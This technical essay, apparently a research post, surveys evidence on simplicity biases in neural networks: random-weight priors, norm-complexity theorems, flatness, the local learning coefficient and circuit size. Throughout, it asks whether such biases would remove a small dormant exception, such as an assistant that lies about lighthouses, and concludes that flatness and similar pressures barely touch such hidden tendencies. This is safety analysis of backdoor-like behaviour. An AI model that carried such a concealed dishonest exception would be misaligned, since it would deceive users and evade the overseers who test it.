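Some of the best evidence that networks favour functions with short descriptions comes from untrained networks. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew 100 million random weight settings for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so each function corresponds to a string of 128 bits, and there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly have contained no repeats.

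Some functions came up many times. A function's probability fell exponentially with its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which estimates description length from the amount of repetition in a string. The network could also represent complicated functions, because it learned all 1,000 randomly chosen functions that the team trained it on.

Random networks are spread almost evenly across levels of complexity, rather than concentrated on simple functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, but Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found that the probability of each one falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the two effects nearly cancel. This is still a huge bias towards simplicity compared with picking functions uniformly at random, which nearly always gives one close to the maximum complexity.

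Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias to test whether it matters. In networks whose units apply the tanh function, larger initial weights make complicated functions more likely. At the largest setting, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this did not offset the much larger number of complicated functions. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the weaker bias made many more errors than those with the stronger bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated.

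The random-weight probabilities also predicted the results of training. Mingard and colleagues restricted those probabilities to functions that fit the training examples, then compared the result with networks trained by gradient descent. The two distributions over complexity were similar. Experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs showed the same pattern, though the measure of complexity was cruder there.

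A preference for short descriptions is much stronger evidence against a particular exception, such as a lie about lighthouses, than against there being some unwanted exception. If a function gives the same output on all 128 inputs, specifying one input where the output should change takes 7 bits. Under the 2^(−K) rule, each altered function is therefore 128 times less likely than the original, but there are 128 of them, so together they are about as likely as the original. Likewise, a particular 20-bit exception may be a million times less likely than no exception, but there could be up to a million exceptions of that length. Most exceptions would not be misaligned, however.

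In these experiments, Mingard and colleagues recorded the function each network computed when it first fit its training data, so the results don't show whether further training would remove an exception that a network already has. The team also expects biases from the optimizer to be important in large language models.

### Short programs that are hard for a network

Valle Pérez and colleagues' theoretical argument gives only an upper bound on a function's probability under random weights:

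P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the network. The bound holds because a code can give frequent functions short descriptions. If random weights produce f with probability P, about log₂(1/P) bits are enough to identify f, given a fixed description of the network. But a function with a short program may still be very rare.

For example, "output the input unchanged" is a very short program, but a plain feed-forward network has separate weights for each output, so it must learn the rule again for every digit. Suppose such a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on odd ones, which all end in 1. It can fit the data perfectly by always outputting 1 as the last digit, and then it gets every even number wrong. In most programming languages, "copy the input, but make the last digit 1" is a longer program than "copy the input", but it may be easier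 for the network to learn, because a constant output needs no connection to the input.

Training may not find a simple solution even when the objective explicitly rewards short descriptions. Shaw and colleagues designed a training objective based on a two-part code and hand-built a simple solution to an algorithmic task. The objective favoured this solution, which also worked well on new inputs, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find it.

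Some theory supports a broader bias. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite a proof that random weights in a wide network are disproportionately likely to give functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A narrow network is a kind of short description, but they say it is not yet known whether the bias extends to all short programs.

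### When a small norm means a short program

Some functions with short programs are hard for ordinary networks because their fixed number of layers prevents them from repeating a step as often as a program can. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly while their working memory grows. These networks can run any program. Musat also assumed constant precision, meaning every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed number δ, up to some maximum size.

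For a network with weights w, let

N(w) = (|w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p) / δ^p

With p = 2, this is the squared L2 norm in units of δ². Musat proved that the smallest value of N(w) among all networks that compute f satisfies

min N(w) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity. So in these networks, the smallest possible norm depends almost entirely on the length of the shortest program, at least for very complicated functions. (A related theorem by Arthur Jacot connects a norm to circuit size instead.)

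The argument relies heavily on the assumption of constant precision. Under that assumption, each non-zero weight has a size of at least δ and adds at least 1 to N, so a network can't have more than N non-zero weights. Real-valued weights could be arbitrarily small, especially in front of a normalization layer.

The first half of the proof turns a network with a small norm into a short program. Deleting every unit whose incoming weights are all zero leaves at most about N units, so the weight matrices have at most about N rows and columns. The program lists the non-zero weights. Recording their values and how many are in each row takes a number of bits proportional to N, and recording the column of each weight takes log₂ N bits per weight. Adding a fixed program that simulates looped transformers gives a description of f with about N log₂ N bits, plus a term proportional to N. Since K(f) can't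 be larger than that, N can't be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The second half turns a short program into a network with a small norm. Take a program of n bits and a square weight matrix with n/(log₂ n)² rows and columns. Most of its entries are zero, and the positions of the non-zero entries encode the program. Each non-zero entry could be in any of a huge number of places, so its position carries many bits. Counting the possible patterns shows that

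k = n / (log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n)

non-zero entries are enough to store any n-bit program. The network also needs a circuit that reads the matrix one entry at a time and copies the program into working memory, and an interpreter that runs it. The reading circuit grows more slowly than k and the interpreter has a fixed size, so both become negligible for long programs, and k approaches n/log₂ n.

### Too coarse for a small exception

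The theorem is asymptotic, which limits what we can infer from it about a small misaligned tendency. Suppose an assistant's shortest program has a billion bits, 20 of which encode a dormant exception. (Nobody knows the real figures for any language model.) The formula K/log₂ K gives about 33 million. Removing the exception lowers this by about 0.6, which is less than a single non-zero weight would add.

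But Musat's construction needs about 97 million non-zero weights to store a billion-bit program, nearly three times what the formula gives. The difference is roughly a hundred million times as large as the exception's share. Relative to the formula's figure, it shrinks very slowly as programs get longer. Even for a program of 10¹⁰⁰ bits, the construction would need about 11% more weights than the formula gives. So the theorem can't show whether the smallest honest network has a lower norm than the smallest network with the exception, let alone which of them training would produce.

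Musat also proved that if the strength of weight decay suits the complexity of the task, the best possible trade-off between training loss and weight norm gives a two-part code whose total length is close to the shortest possible. "Close" again means that the ratio of the two lengths approaches 1. A billion-bit code that is 1% too long still has room for 10 million unnecessary bits, or half a million 20-bit exceptions. Musat notes that the function with the best trade-off need not be the one with the shortest code.

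Shaw and colleagues prove a tighter guarantee for their own codes, which come within a fixed number of bits of the optimum as a transformer's resources grow. But that number could easily be larger than 20.

Both of Musat's results also concern global optima, the best networks of any size. They don't describe how training changes the weights, and training with weight decay may not reach the smallest norm. The networks in the proof store a program as a pattern in a matrix and then interpret it, and the theorem is no reason to expect gradient descent to find networks like these.

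The link between norm and program length doesn't carry over to random weights either. Musat considered ever larger looped networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce output. Musat describes these results as partial, and leaves open whether the first kind of network might still favour short programs in some other way. Musat's theorem therefore doesn't explain Mingard and colleagues' finding that random weights favour simple functions, which rests on separate evidence from networks without loops.

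### Short in which language?

Program length depends on the programming language, but by the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes K(f) by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. That constant is negligible for a long enough program, but a translator might take thousands of bits, so adding a 20-bit exception to a function can make its shortest program longer in one reasonable language and shorter in another.

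Ebtekar and colleagues give an example using arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, where counting starts again at 0 after 18. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must guess f(0). The rule f(x) = x gives 0. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the data equally well and gives 9. The first looks simpler in ordinary notation, but a language could have a one-letter command for the second. Any set of prior probabilities amounts to a preference for short descriptions in a language that gives the most likely functions the shortest names.

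This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes Solomonoff's prior will show what simplicity really is. Computability is another problem. For any computable method of prediction, another program can work out its next prediction and output the opposite, so no computable method succeeds on every computable sequence. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses a general form of this argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, to show that Solomonoff's approach can't provide a universal predictor that is computable in the desired sense.

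Ebtekar and colleagues propose to measure length relative to what the learner already has. They call this background an "information vantage point". Programs can look things up in it at no cost beyond the bits needed to say where to look. The text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of bits to write out in full, but someone who knows the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". If q is the background information and x is the data, the description length is

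log₂(1/M^q(x))

where M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q produces output that begins with x. The language matters much less under this definition, because q can contain interpreters for every language the learner has.

They prove that, up to a constant, a predictor can beat this method only to the extent that it contains information about the data that q lacks. The theorem is about an ideal learner with unlimited computing time. They think today's leading AI systems roughly approximate such a learner, but call the evidence preliminary.

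For a pretrained network, q could include the network's own weights, so that any concept the network has already learned takes few bits to specify. A program written from scratch to lie about lighthouses would need a long definition of a lighthouse. A pretrained model that has the concept needs only a pointer to it, which takes about 20 bits if the model has a million equally accessible concepts. The model presumably also has a concept of lying. A tendency that would take thousands of bits to describe from scratch could therefore be a very small addition to a pretrained model.

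Donoway and colleagues define a practical measure of this kind for fine-tuning. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a pretrained model. Alice sends the training outputs one at a time, both of them update their copies after each one, and the cost of each output depends on how well the current copy predicts it. Subtracting what the final model would need for the same number of new examples gives the excess description length:

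EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i before the model has trained on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose encoding five outputs in turn takes 8, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, for a total of 13, and encoding each new output with the final model takes 0.5 bits. Encoding five outputs with the final model would still take 2.5 bits, so the model has absorbed 10.5 bits of useful information.

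In one of Donoway and colleagues' theoretical cases, a learner needs only one training example to pick the right rule from many it already has. They suggest this is why a little fine-tuning can sometimes bring out an ability a model already had, while teaching it a new one takes much more data. A few examples of false answers might be enough to select a form of dishonesty that a pretrained model can already represent. But excess description length depends on performance on examples like those in training, so a tendency that never affects such examples adds nothing to it.

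The choice of background model can reverse which assistant counts as simpler. If the background model is honest about lighthouses, describing an assistant that lies about them takes extra bits. If the background model already tells that lie, describing the lying assistant takes no extra bits, but describing an honest one does, because the correction has to be specified.

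## Flatness: solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights

A flat solution takes fewer bits to store than a sharp one because its weights don't have to be set as precisely. Small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss around a flat solution but raise it a lot around a sharp one.

### Curvature and the worst nearby loss

The usual definition of sharpness relies on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so for a small change δ to the weights

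L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ

Researchers mostly summarize H by its top eigenvalue or its trace. The top eigenvalue is the largest curvature in any direction. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the curvature over all directions. Adding random noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss by an average of about ½σ² times the trace.

Another definition uses the worst loss within a small radius r. In the version that Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) use in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, sharpness is proportional to

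max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of [L(w + δ) − L(w)] / (1 + L(w))

For small r and a loss near zero, this is about r²/2 times the top eigenvalue.

When a model is linear in its weights and trained with squared error, all its perfect fits are equally flat. For example, the earlier two-weight model f(x) = ax + bx³ has a loss of ⅔(a + b − 1)² on its three training points. The Hessian of this loss is the same everywhere, so the straight line and the pure cubic are equally flat. Perfect fits differ in flatness only when the model's weights interact, for example by multiplying each other.

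### Flat solutions need fewer digits

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber connected flatness to description length in *Flat Minima* (1997). If the loss has curvature h along one weight, that weight can move by √(2ε/h) in either direction before the loss rises by ε. If the curvature is 100 times greater, the weight can move only a tenth as far, so storing it takes about 3.3 more bits (log₂ 10). Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that networks in flat regions therefore have short descriptions and should overfit less.

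Their argument is about the bits needed for the weights, not about the shortest program for the function, K(f).

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues showed that many measures of flatness can change without any change in what the network does. A model with two weights, f(x) = abx, is enough to see the problem. Train it on one example with input 1 and wanted output 1, using the loss ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 is a perfect fit, and the Hessian there is

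H = [ b² 1 ; 1 a² ]

Its trace is a² + b². Now start at a = b = 1, multiply a by 10 and divide b by 10:

| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for input x | x | x |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst rise in loss within radius 0.05 | 0.0026 | 0.125 |
| Squared L2 norm | 2 | 100.01 |

The function is the same, but both kinds of sharpness have risen about fiftyfold. The L2 norm has the same weakness.

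The trick works in ReLU networks too, because multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by 10 multiplies its output by 10. For networks with one hidden layer of such units, Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent whose top eigenvalue is as large as you like. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help either. In the two-weight model, that region is a strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip gets thinner as a grows, but it never ends and its area is infinite, so every solution is infinitely flat by this measure.

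Rescaling the weights affects the argument about digits less than it affects the trace. At (10, 0.1), b needs 3.3 more bits of precision than before, but a needs 3.3 fewer, so the total is unchanged.

### How gradient noise flattens a solution

The objection shows that badly scaled networks exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) rescaled networks partway through training and found that their flatness soon returned to a typical value.

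Gradient noise can have this effect, and the two-weight model shows how. Suppose that at each step the target is randomly 0 or 2 instead of 1. Write r for the current error, ab minus the target. A gradient step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, and multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) · old (a² − b²)

Without noise, r goes to zero and the imbalance between the weights stops changing, but noise keeps r around 1 in size, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. With a step size of 0.001, the imbalance falls by a factor of about 2.7 every million steps. In a run that starts at (10, 0.1), the Hessian trace falls from 100 to about 2.1 over five million steps, while ab fluctuates around 1. A weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the imbalance about 200 times as fast.

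Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, worked out the general case. Noise keeps moving the weights off the set of solutions, and the gradient keeps pulling them back. Because the curvature varies along the set, the two effects don't quite cancel, which leaves a small, steady push along the set. When the noise comes from randomly perturbed labels, the push is in the direction that lowers the Hessian trace fastest. Its size is proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, so it takes about 1/η² steps to have a visible effect.

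The theorem requires a smooth loss, a smooth surface of solutions and very small steps. It allows other kinds of noise, but the kind of noise determines what training reduces. Random batches may provide no noise. Under squared error, a network that fits every example exactly has a zero gradient on each one, so every batch also has a zero gradient. Language models never fit every example exactly, so their gradients stay noisy, but their weights also never reach a surface of exact solutions, which the theorem assumes.

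*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, for the networks it covers, training with label noise again takes about 1/η² steps to get close to the smallest trace of any zero-loss solution, not just a local minimum of the trace.

In the two-weight model, the drift changes the curvature but not the function. With more weights it can change both. Take the earlier model with three inputs in which each weight is a product, ŷ = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + u₃v₃x₃, and train it on the input (1.1, 1, 1) with wanted output 3. The solution with the smallest L2 norm uses only the first input. The Hessian trace, however, is

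(u₁² + v₁²)x₁² + (u₂² + v₂²)x₂² + (u₃² + v₃²)x₃²

and the squares of the inputs make the first one expensive. A solution that uses only the first input has a trace of at least 6.6, while solutions that use only the other two can reach 6. On the new input (1, 0, 0), the smallest-norm solution answers 2.73 and the flattest solutions answer 0. A preference for small weights and a preference for flatness therefore lead to opposite rules in this model.

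Li and colleagues analysed a closely related model with d inputs, of which only κ matter. With label noise, training needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d to find the right rule. Gradient descent without noise, from a certain kind of large starting point, needs a number proportional to d.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Developers can also aim for flatness directly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method designed to lower the worst loss within a radius ρ of the current weights. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. It has often improved accuracy on image tasks.

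Flatness may not be the reason trained networks do well on new data. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that, in networks with two layers of weights, whether flat solutions do well on new data depends on the data and the architecture. In some set-ups, flatness provably guarantees good results on new data. In others, some of the flattest solutions do badly on new data, and methods that minimize sharpness find them. In still others, such bad flat solutions exist but the same methods find good ones, so something other than flatness must account for their success.

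### Measures that survive rescaling

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure flatness using percentage changes in the weights instead of absolute ones, by multiplying each entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hessian by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight model, all four entries then become 1 wherever ab = 1, so the trace is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

Relative flatness applies a similar correction to whole layers. Zhang and colleagues point out that such corrections can still fail if someone rescales individual neurons. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a separate problem with the approximation that researchers use because exact relative flatness takes a lot of computation. A classifier turns one score per class into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Class weights of (1, −1), (2, 0) and (101, 99) therefore define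 the same two-class predictor. But the approximation contains the sum of the squared weights, which is 2, 4 and 20,002. Subtracting the average across classes from each class's weights fixes this.

The gap matters most when researchers add the approximation to the loss to test whether flatness causes good generalization. Opazo showed that networks that make identical predictions then receive different updates, depending on how their weights are written. An earlier study had used such a penalty to argue that networks need flatness to grok. In Opazo's long training runs on small photographs, the penalty suppressed generalization, and removing it reversed the effect. The evidence that the penalty specifically delayed generalization after memorization was less consistent.

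Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, replace distance in weight space with distance between predictions. They measure sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian of the loss and G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change as the weights change. They prove that this sharpness stays the same under smooth reparametrizations that preserve the function, and that under certain assumptions about the noise, training concentrates where sharpness is small. In experiments they use only the diagonal of G, and the resulting measure is approximately invariant rather than exactly so.

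This measure also requires G to be invertible, but G isn't invertible even for f(x) = abx, because changing a and b together can leave every prediction the same. For a model that fits every example exactly under squared error, H and G are proportional. The measure, where it exists, therefore has the same value at every perfect fit and can't be used to rank them.

Instead of flatness, Zhang and colleagues prefer to use the probability that random weights produce the function, which Mingard and colleagues estimated. This probability depends only on the function, so rescaling can't affect it. In their image experiments, it predicted test error more reliably than flatness did, including after rescaling. The link between flatness and test error weakened considerably when they trained with Adam or with a method designed to seek flat regions.

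### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is also unchanged by rescaling, and a formula based on it describes how simplicity trades off against loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced the LLC in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. It builds on Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same function.

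Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. Halving the tolerated loss divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves.

If the loss is an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2. Each weight that has no effect on the loss lowers λ by ½. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = ¼ at the origin, compared with 1 for the bowl w₁² + w₂². In the model f(x) = abx, the weights can move along the curve ab = 1 without changing the loss, but not across it, so λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters λ.

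The LLC roughly counts how many directions the data constrains, while the Hessian also records how tightly. For example, the losses w² and 100w² differ in curvature but both have λ = ½. The steeper one needs about 3.3 more bits at every tolerance, but that difference goes into the constant c.

The trade-off formula comes from Bayesian statistics. Start with a spread of probability over all weight settings and update it on n training examples. The probability that ends up near a given solution is approximately e^(−F), where

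F = n · L + λ · log n

L is the average training loss, and log is the natural logarithm. A lower F means more probability. Suppose that solution A has an LLC of 50, while B has an LLC of 60 and a loss that is lower by 0.001. B's lower loss is worth 0.001n and its extra complexity costs 10 log n:

| Training examples | Value of B's lower loss | Cost of B's higher LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 |
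| 117,000 | 117 | 117 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 |

B becomes more probable than A only above about 117,000 examples. With less data, A is more probable even though it fits slightly worse. If the two losses were equal, A would remain more probable with any amount of data, by a factor that grows as n¹⁰. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same formula to grokking, where a switch from one solution to another should show up as a change in λ.

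The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner. The idea that gradient descent behaves the same way is a hypothesis, as Wang and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning*, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists it as a central open question. Wang and Murfet provide some indirect support. They trained transformers on a bracket-matching task that two different rules solve perfectly. When they reweighted the data to change the rules' LLCs, the share of networks that learned each rule shifted.

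Nobody can compute the LLC of a large network exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by letting the weights wander around the solution under noisy gradient steps and recording how far the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = (n / log n) · (average loss nearby − loss at the solution)

With a million examples, an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an LLC of about 72. The estimator was accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true LLC is known. In an image classifier, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated LLC and better test accuracy, even though most runs had a training loss close to zero.

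### LLC and compression in language models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues tested the connection between the LLC and description length. They proved that some two-part code needs only about λ log n more than the best possible code for the data, where λ is the learning coefficient. This extends Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea to cases where many weight settings give the same function.

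They then compressed models from Pythia, a family of open language models saved at many points during training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated LLC tolerated less rounding. Across a large range of checkpoints from models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of values needed to stay within that loss limit rose linearly with the LLC, with an R² of 0.98.

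The fit is impressive, but it leaves out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, so other things that change during training could contribute to the fit. Urdshals and colleagues warn that LLC estimates depend on the estimator's settings and probably differ from the true values. The tolerance also matters for small tendencies, because a rise of 0.5 in the average loss is so large that rounding could destroy much rare behaviour without raising the loss that much.

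The LLC of these language models rose as they learned, so training does not always simplify a network by this measure. A preference for low LLC applies between solutions with similar loss, and does not imply that the LLC falls over time.

### What flatness explains

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that the networks that did best on new data were often the sharper ones. They trained image classifiers from the same ten starting points with and without common regularizers, and measured sharpness in ways designed to withstand rescaling. These are some of their results for one network on small photographs (the training accuracy follows from the gap they report):

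| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Relative flatness score (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100% | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 75 |
| Random crops and rotations | 88.6% | 99.0% | 2,903 |
| Crops, rotations and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 4,971 |

Even SAM, which is designed to find flat solutions, made the network sharper by this score. On a harder set of images, though, SAM or weight decay alone didn't always increase sharpness.

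Some of the large differences in sharpness in the table may reflect how confident each network is. The curvature of the usual classification loss shrinks as a network becomes more certain of its predictions. In Opazo's formula for the last layer, a two-class prediction made with 90% confidence has about 900 times the curvature of one made with 99.99% confidence, other things being equal. The two sharpest networks in the table had fitted their training data less completely, so they were probably less certain.

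In a smaller experiment that is easier to interpret, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the new points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Training on random labels, which forces a network to memorize, raised sharpness much further. A solution can therefore be sharp because the network has memorized noise or because the correct rule requires precision.

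Sharpness explains generalization better when it is combined with a measure of complexity. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen pairs of measures, each made up of one sharpness measure and one complexity measure. Whenever one trained network was both flatter and less complex than another, the researchers checked whether it also had the smaller gap between test loss and training loss. The failure rate is the share of these comparisons in which it did not.

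The size of the changes to the weights mattered a great deal. For one image network, pairing the Hessian trace with parameter norm gave a failure rate of 49.5%, about as bad as guessing. Replacing the trace with the average rise in loss under large random changes, typically half the size of each weight, cut the rate to 3.4%. This fits poorly with the theory of gradient noise, which explains a drift towards low curvature right at the solution, because the flatness that best predicts test performance extends much further out.

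The failure rate also depended on the complexity measure. When Cheng and colleagues pooled networks with four architectures, large-scale sharpness failed in 29.9% of comparisons when paired with parameter norm, but in only 2.1% when paired with the overall size of the network's outputs. For one type of network, every pair failed in at least about 28% of comparisons, and the cause is unknown.

Measures of the function itself may come closer to what different regularizers have in common. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*. Their geometric complexity is the average squared slope of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs:

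GC = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖²

In image classifiers, geometric complexity fell with stronger L2 penalties, stronger penalties on sharpness, noisier labels, larger steps and smaller batches. The two-weight model shows why flatness might have this effect. The slope of f(x) = abx is ab. The Hessian trace grows with a² + b², which is never less than 2|ab|, so a small trace forces a small slope. Rescaling a and b can change the trace without changing the slope. Dherin and colleagues derived a similar inequality for deep networks, but it puts pressure on the slope only under certain conditions. Their experiments covered only image data.

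### Only the training data counts

All these flatness measures use the training loss, and geometric complexity uses the network's slopes at the training inputs, so none of them restricts what the network does on other inputs. Dherin and colleagues note that a network can have low geometric complexity and still vary steeply where there is no training data.

For example, the model f(x) = ax + bx³ can fit the three training points perfectly with a straight line, which has a geometric complexity of 1. The perfect fit with the lowest geometric complexity, ⅔, is the curve with a = 4/3 and b = −1/3. This curve is still rising gently at x = 1 but soon turns downwards. It gives 0 at x = 2 and −5 at x = 3, where the straight line gives 2 and 3.

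Dormant behaviour has no effect on flatness. Suppose the model built from products has a fourth input that is 0 in every training example, and that u₄v₄ = 5. The network then responds strongly to an input it has never received. The loss doesn't depend on u₄ or v₄, so their entries in the Hessian are zero, and the LLC is the same as it would be if both weights were 0. Neither gradient noise nor SAM moves them, because both work through the gradient of the training loss, but weight decay would shrink them.

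If the fourth input equals 1 in one of every million training examples, and the target output includes the response, the response adds as little as 0.00001 to a Hessian trace of about 6. The pressure to flatten it is therefore weak.

Real networks rarely store a dormant response in separate weights. If the response shares weights with behaviour that the training data elicits, flattening the loss on that data can also change the response, and could make it either weaker or stronger.

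## Circuit size and circuit count: fewer parts

Whether a dormant response has its own weights depends on how the network divides its work into parts. Circuit size is the number of elementary operations in a computation, and circuit count is the number of separate mechanisms that carry it out. The two measures can rank computations differently. For example, one mechanism of 1,000 operations is simpler by count than ten mechanisms of 50 operations each, but it is twice the size.

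### Small circuits and short programs

In complexity theory, a circuit is a set of connected logic gates, usually AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a toy assistant answers true-or-false questions with a single bit. Let t be the true answer, and let s be 1 if the question is about lighthouses and 0 otherwise. The honest assistant outputs t. An assistant that lies about lighthouses has to flip t whenever s is 1, which takes four gates:

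(t OR s) AND NOT (t AND s)

If the assistant already computes s for another purpose, the lie adds only those four gates to a circuit that may have billions. Otherwise, the lie also needs a lighthouse detector, which could be much larger. By circuit count, the lie is one extra mechanism in both cases.

A short program can need an enormous circuit. "Scramble the input with this rule a billion times" is a short instruction, but a circuit has no loops, so it needs a separate set of gates for each round unless the rule has a shortcut.

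A small circuit always has a short description, because listing its gates describes it. Jacot (2026) points out in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* that there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, since each gate has one of three types and at most two inputs. Identifying one of them therefore takes about T · log₂(3T²) bits, or 21,500 bits for a circuit of 1,000 gates. So a learner that looks for the smallest circuit gets much of the benefit of looking for the shortest program. It does worse mainly on tasks where a short program has to run for many steps.

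Ordinary neural networks have no loops either, unlike those in Musat's theorem, so circuit size suits them better than program length does.

### From weights to logic gates

Gate counts are whole numbers, so gradient descent can't reduce them in small steps. Jacot's main result relates gate counts to a quantity that varies continuously with the weights.

Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that approximates a function f to within an error of ε. Smaller errors need more gates, and Jacot classifies functions by how fast the number grows:

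C(f, ε) ≤ (M/ε)^γ

Here a larger M means that the function needs more gates for the same error. If γ is 2, halving the error takes four times as many gates, and if γ is 4, it takes sixteen times as many. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by averaging random samples, correspond to γ = 2, because halving their error takes four times as many samples. Jacot's theory covers functions with γ above 2, which he calls the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime. He places language modelling far inside this regime, based on published error rates.

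In this regime, the circuit-size measure M of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their separate M values, however many functions there are. The proof approximates the sum by sampling its terms at random, using many rough circuits and a few accurate ones. Above γ = 2, the accurate circuits account for most of the gates, so the rough ones add little. The set of functions with small M is therefore nearly convex, meaning that a mixture of these functions also has a fairly small M. A norm has the same property, which is why Jacot could hope to match circuit size with a norm.

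The networks in the theorem are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. A simplified version of Jacot's complexity measure for them is

R(w) = Σᵢ |wᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂wᵢ‖

This is an L1 norm in which each weight counts in proportion to how strongly it affects the output on typical inputs. Unlike the norms in the earlier sections, it doesn't change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the function the same. For the model f(x) = abx with inputs of typical size 1, R is 2|ab|, so it equals 2 at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

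A network with a small R still works after heavy pruning. Suppose we delete weights at random, with influential weights more likely to be kept, and scale up the remaining weights to compensate. If about n weights remain, the expected error is roughly R/√n, so an error of ε needs about R²/ε² weights. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, 10,000 weights are enough, whether the network started with a million or a billion. This argument is approximate, and the rigorous proof uses a larger version of R that also accounts for how much later layers can magnify an error.

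The theorem bounds circuit size from both sides. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it has two parts for any exponent ω greater than 1:

- If circuits with about ε^(−ω) gates approximate a function, so do residual networks with R of about ε^(1−ω).
- If residual networks with R of about ε^(1−ω) approximate a function, so do circuits with about ε^(−2ω) gates.

The exponent doubles between the first part and the second. Minimizing R therefore guarantees only that the circuit's size is at most the square of the smallest possible size. If a million gates are enough, the guarantee allows up to a trillion, enough for almost a billion unnecessary mechanisms of 1,000 gates each.

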